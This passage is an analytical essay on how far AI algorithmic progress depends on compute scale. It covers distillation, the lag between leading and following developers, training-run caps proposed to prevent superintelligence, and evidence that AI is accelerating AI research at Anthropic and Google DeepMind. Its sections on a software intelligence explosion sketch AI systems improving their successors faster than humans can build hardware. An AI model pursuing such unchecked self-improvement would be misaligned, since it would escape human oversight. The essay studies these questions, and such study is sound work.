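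This reply weakens the case that export controls would stop such discoveries, because DeepSeek had 2,048 H800s, far more than hundreds. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that its problem was chip bans, not money, but the company could still have had enough chips for research and too few for the largest training runs.

### Late adopters, copying and distillation

A developer who adopts a published method late doesn't have to pay for its discovery and needs only enough compute for the method to help. That amount stays fixed while compute gets cheaper. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that a dollar buys about 10^17 FLOP, so $1,000 buys about 10^20. According to the fitted curves, the Transformer's gain over an LSTM is about 90× at that budget, so hobbyists can now get most of the gain that only large laboratories could get in 2017.

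Copying a new AI model can be quick. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories released reasoning models within months of the first one, OpenAI's o1. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and a speculative guess is that o1 used ten times as much.

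But leading companies can copy too. They can read DeepSeek's papers as easily as DeepSeek can read theirs, and they can hire people from smaller laboratories. Copying also doesn't remove the need for research compute. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs.

Distillation favours the follower more clearly, since the leader has to train the teacher model. It also works against scale-dependent gains, because a smaller student can learn what the teacher learned from its extra compute. Distilling DeepSeek-R1 takes only about 4 billion tokens of text. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens of them.

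The gains vary a lot by task and by the size of the student. These are the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and of smaller models that learned from it, on two maths tests and one of graduate-level science:

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (37B active) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 7B student | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

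The smallest student keeps most of the MATH score but loses about half of the GPQA score, so a saving calculated from MATH alone would be far too high. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces compute several-fold across a broad range of abilities, which would narrow a tenfold gap without closing it. The evidence is thin. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, but distillation was only one of the methods its developers used. Leading companies can also keep their best models private.

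### Whether the leader's advantage shrinks

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that developers with small budgets will nearly catch up without any distillation, because each further reduction in loss gets smaller. They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 with a leader whose spending grows 3.57-fold a year. Both get hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. After t years the difference in their losses is

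gap = A · [(2.8 · 1.4)^t · C₀]^(−a) − A · [(2.8 · 1.4 · 3.57)^t · C₀]^(−a)

with A = 1,070, a = 0.155 and C₀ = 10^20 FLOP. The gap starts at zero, peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years and falls to 0.09 after ten. The leader's spending matters less and less, because both losses approach the irreducible loss. With the much flatter curve from Kaplan and colleagues' study, the peak comes after about ten years.

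The formula assumes that both developers make the same algorithmic progress, but scale-dependence implies that they don't. Forethought's estimate for a budget fixed at 10^18 FLOP amounts to about 1.9× a year. If the small developer progresses at that rate instead of 2.8×, the gap's peak rises to about 0.30 and moves to nearly four years, and the gap after ten years is 0.17 instead of 0.09. The gap still closes, but it is larger and closes more slowly.

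The more serious problem is that a small difference in loss may not mean a small difference in ability. In the original formula, the small developer's excess loss after ten years is still seven times the leader's. If the hardest abilities depend on removing the last bit of excess loss, the leader keeps an important advantage. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are themselves unsure whether the model holds when AI systems compete directly, or when they learn from trial and error and synthetic data instead of human text.

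The data from Mertens and colleagues only partly support convergence. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens have closed much of the gap to the best models. But price also reflects cheaper ways of running models, and test scores have a ceiling. When the team used parameter counts as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing, and they call the result inconclusive.

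*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) calls a metric "meek" if even exponentially growing spending gives no permanent lead on it. One example is the share of tasks a model passes, because it can't exceed 100%. The paper also considers a developer who spends a growing budget on more tasks, with the same compute for each. With ten times a poorer rival's compute, this developer can do ten times the work, even if the rival's model is just as good.

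### The lag in late 2026

As of December 2026, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are Chinese, and they trail the best proprietary models by some months. Epoch AI found in April that both Chinese and open models had stayed roughly the same distance behind the frontier on its index of benchmark scores. The gap in training compute had grown, though not dramatically. Total spending on compute was much less equal. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Zhipu AI's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap in ability may be widening.

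A constant lag between two developers is weak evidence about whether gains depend on scale. Suppose both use the same methods, one always has ten times the other's compute, and both increase their compute 4.2-fold a year. The follower then reaches the leader's present compute, and so its present performance, after ln 10/ln 4.2 years, or about 19 months. This lag is the same however steeply performance rises with compute.

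The length of the lag is more informative. If only more compute had improved models, a tenfold gap would mean a lag of 19 months. If shared methods and data also made compute three times more effective every year, the lag would be about 11 months, and distillation would shorten it further. A lag of some months suggests that followers benefit from something besides their own growing compute, unless the gap in training compute is well below tenfold. This is evidence against the view that all recent progress came from scaling up a few old inventions, but not against the view that the Transformer has a steeper curve.

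New US rules may change the compute gap. Chinese developers had been able to use Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips overseas.

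Slower releases would show that Moonshot needs compute, but not that its methods work better at scale. Even if every gain were the same at every scale, a developer whose chips took twice as long to finish the same run would release half as often. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare how much the same published method saved Moonshot and a much larger rival, each at its own compute budget.

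## What would happen to progress if compute stopped growing

Chip controls hold back some developers while others keep expanding, but compute could also stop growing for everyone. Researchers have considered two ways this might happen. AI systems might take over AI research and improve so quickly that nobody could build new data centres in time, leaving the hardware roughly fixed. Alternatively, governments might agree to cap the size of training runs. In both cases, progress would depend on how far algorithms can improve without larger training runs.

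### Two formulas for capability

The usual model multiplies algorithms by compute:

C = A · T

Here C is an AI system's capability, T is training compute, and A is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when reaching a given capability takes less training compute. Algorithms and compute are interchangeable in this model, so if researchers triple A every year, C triples every year even if T never changes.

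An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) · T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms raise capability only while A is below T. Once A reaches T, there isn't enough compute to make use of further improvements, and capability stays at T². The table uses small numbers to compare the formulas.

| Algorithmic efficiency A | C = A · T, with T = 10 | C = min(A, T) · T, with T = 10 | C = min(A, T) · T, with T = 100 |
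|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 |

If compute (T) stays at 10, capability grows indefinitely under the usual formula but stops at 100 under the alternative. If T then rises to 100, the algorithms that had been useless under the alternative start to help. At A = 1,000, this tenfold increase in compute makes the system 100 times more capable.

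The paper offers the second formula as an illustration. If developers found methods that suit large runs because compute was growing, the formula may reflect their incentives more than the limits of algorithms. Researchers also couldn't test methods that needed more compute than they had. An AI system trying to improve itself on fixed hardware would have reason to get more out of small runs instead, a shift that economists call directed technical change. The paper concludes that rapid self-improvement may still be possible on fixed compute, but only through such a shift.

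The nanoGPT speedrun is also hard to reconcile with the extreme formula. Under that formula, capability depends only on compute once A exceeds T, so nobody could then reach a given capability with less compute. But the contestants cut the text needed to reach a fixed loss 14-fold in less than a year. Many of their ideas were old, so this pace probably can't last, but small runs clearly had room for improvement.

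### Automated research on fixed hardware

A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve the algorithms and data behind their successors, the successors do the same work better, and progress speeds up without more hardware. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the loop sustains its own acceleration if three quantities multiply to more than 1:

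- **Return to research.** This is the percentage rise in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort. The paper uses 1, because it estimates that both have grown about threefold a year.
- **Effect of capability on research.** This is the proportional rise in research effort when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks.
- **Effect of algorithms on capability.** The paper uses 6.5, which means that models gain about 4.5 index points each time algorithmic efficiency doubles.

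With these values, each index point has to add about 15% (1/6.5) to research effort for the loop to sustain itself. Anthropic staff reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. The paper spreads that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives 4^(1/16), or about 9% a point. That is below 15%, and the fourfold figure is very likely too high according to the paper, so the loop probably wasn't sustaining itself over that period. The paper also predicts that the gain per point will keep rising.

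Scale-dependence weakens the loop in two places. First, the value of 6.5 comes from measuring how much extra compute improves models, and the paper applies it to algorithms by assuming they are interchangeable with compute. Second, under the extreme formula, better algorithms add nothing once A exceeds T, so the product falls to zero and the loop stops, however good the AI researchers are.

The return to research may also be too high. The threefold yearly gain comes from a period when compute was growing fast, and part of it was older methods paying off in larger runs. Here is how the condition changes if only that rate changes:

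| Algorithmic progress per year | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 10× (Anson Ho's best guess) | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3× (value in the paper) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 1.9× (Forethought's estimate with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP) | 0.58 | 26% |

At a rate of 10× a year, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. At 1.9× a year, the same gain would be about a third of what is needed. But the 10× rate was estimated for conditions in which compute was growing, so it can't be applied to fixed hardware without knowing how much of the rate came from that growth.

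Earlier studies of the intelligence explosion assumed gains of 3× a year. In the review for Epoch AI, Ho considers that rate too low, and raising it makes an explosion look more likely. But those studies also credited research effort with gains that came from larger training runs. After weighing both corrections, Ho now thinks an explosion is less likely than before but doesn't rule it out, and gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold software gain in one year. Better data could weaken the compute bottleneck, since AI systems might build better training environments without larger runs.

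If total compute stopped growing, the largest training runs could still grow for a while. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. A company in that position could train a model with up to ten times as much compute by giving up its experiments, but it could do this only once.

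### Methods that nobody can test yet

Forethought agrees that slower past progress at fixed compute is a reason to expect slower progress in future. But it argues that the past is also a worse guide because each scale of compute has its own useful methods. Researchers can explore those methods only when they have enough compute for runs of that size, so the gains available at 10^18 FLOP are weak evidence about those available at 10^27. If automated research began after training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP, it might find many methods that nobody could have tested at 10^27.

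Reinforcement learning for reasoning is a plausible example. Developers give a model problems with checkable answers and reinforce the attempts that succeed. A model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from, and Forethought cites work in which small models levelled off far below large ones. Ho similarly thinks reasoning training would have been a waste of time on a model the size of GPT-2. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain function for the Transformer, but nobody has done so for reasoning training.

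Forethought's argument makes a wider range of outcomes plausible, but it doesn't show that progress on fixed hardware would be fast. The pool at a new scale could be nearly empty. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, just two steps account for 88% of the gain over eleven years in which compute grew enormously. The argument also applies only if research stays at a scale that developers have recently reached. If compute stopped growing for long enough, researchers would use up the pool they had enough compute to explore.

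AI agents doing research can also run out of improvements when training compute isn't the obstacle. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a July 2026 METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up nanoGPT training. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per attempt. Spending on human researchers, at about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, kept producing gains for longer. Each training run takes only a few minutes on eight chips, so the agents could try many ideas, and they were probably limited by the quality of those ideas. Newer models may get further.

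### A cap on the largest training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal that Forethought discusses, recommends a limit of 10^24 FLOP per training run, less than a third of the compute used for DeepSeek-V3. According to the proposal, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so a fixed limit would allow more capable models every year.

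If the largest runs today use 10^26 FLOP, a developer at the limit has to become 100 times more efficient to match them. At 3× a year, that takes ln 100/ln 3, or about 4.2 years. Other rates give very different answers:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effect of a 10^24 FLOP run after five years, in today's FLOP | Years to match a 10^26 FLOP run today |
|---|---|---|
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 10^29 | 2 |
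| 3× (the proposal) | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.2 |
| 1.9× (Forethought, compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP) | 2.5 × 10^25 | 7.2 |
| 1.57× (Patel and Han, data and recipes together) | 9.5 × 10^24 | 10 |

Even 1.9× a year may be too fast, because most of that gain comes from the Transformer, which developers at the limit would already have. The other methods in Forethought's estimate gave only 2.6× in eight years, and at that pace catching up would take almost 40 years. However, the 2.6× leaves out gains from better data and treats the gain from mixture of experts as constant.

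Forethought concludes that a hard cap would work better than its supporters have assumed and would reduce the need to ban or monitor algorithmic research. The proposal calls such a ban "controversial and normally a bad idea", so this would remove one of its most contentious parts.

A cap would probably erode faster than the slower rates in the table imply. Those rates come from a period when the best-funded developers were working on ever larger runs and few people were trying to get the most out of small ones. Under a cap, all of these developers would work on runs of 10^24 FLOP or less, and directed technical change would favour methods that weaken the cap. Developers could also distill models that others had trained above the limit before it took effect.

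Forethought discusses a proposal for the opposite policy, *AI 2040*, which would let training runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while slowing algorithmic research. If an undiscovered method had the same advantage in slope as the Transformer had over the LSTM, its gain would grow many times over as the runs got larger. A crude version would then beat a carefully tuned older method, so researchers would need less skill to notice it and restricting research would become less effective. Forethought's example is a badly built Transformer, which might be only 100 times better than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but would still be clearly better.

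### Evidence from Anthropic and Google DeepMind

AI systems already do part of the research at leading companies, though those companies' hardware isn't fixed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study. Over 11 weeks, METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

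The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3× or 3×, and that including models from all developers lowers the estimate on the main benchmark index from 1.9× to 1.4×. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain why progress has accelerated. That doesn't tell us how much progress would remain if training compute stopped growing. If compute had grown by the same factor every year and supplied half of the progress in the earlier period, it would still be supplying the same amount of progress now, and that amount would be lost if compute stopped growing. METR also found no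 obvious bottlenecks over the next year, but that forecast is for a company that can keep adding chips.

The compute used for experiments is a separate matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles the work that researchers get done, a company has a strong incentive to double its research compute too, to test the additional ideas. Progress then doubles, but AI accounts for only 55% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by this share leaves 44% attributable to AI.

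In this model, doubling research labor on fixed hardware would speed up progress by only 2^0.55, or about 1.5×, and a tenfold increase would speed it up about 3.5×. The calculation assumes that Anthropic expanded its research compute in proportion, which Tadepalli infers from the company's incentives, not from data. If adding chips was expensive or slow, AI would account for more of the progress. If thinking substitutes for experiments less well than the formula assumes, extra labor on fixed hardware would help even less.

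The split matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for dramatically faster progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that progress must be twice as fast as its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than more compute or other inputs. Cotra judges from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. If Tadepalli is right that a large part of the acceleration came from AI and extra compute together, the policy's distinction between them becomes hard to apply.

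Outsiders can't check this from public figures. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR saw Anthropic's training compute in each domain, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic told METR that it did this to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

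The public evidence from Google DeepMind is more limited. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the lab, gave recursive self-improvement much of the credit for its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term means AI systems helping scientists design, train, debug and improve their successors.

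A general remark like this is weak evidence about what AI research could achieve on fixed hardware. AI could do much of the work while progress stays on trend, if new ideas are getting harder to find or if AI has replaced work that people would otherwise have done. A lab that is also adding chips could improve faster for that reason alone, and the remark doesn't separate the effect of the chips from the effect of AI's work.
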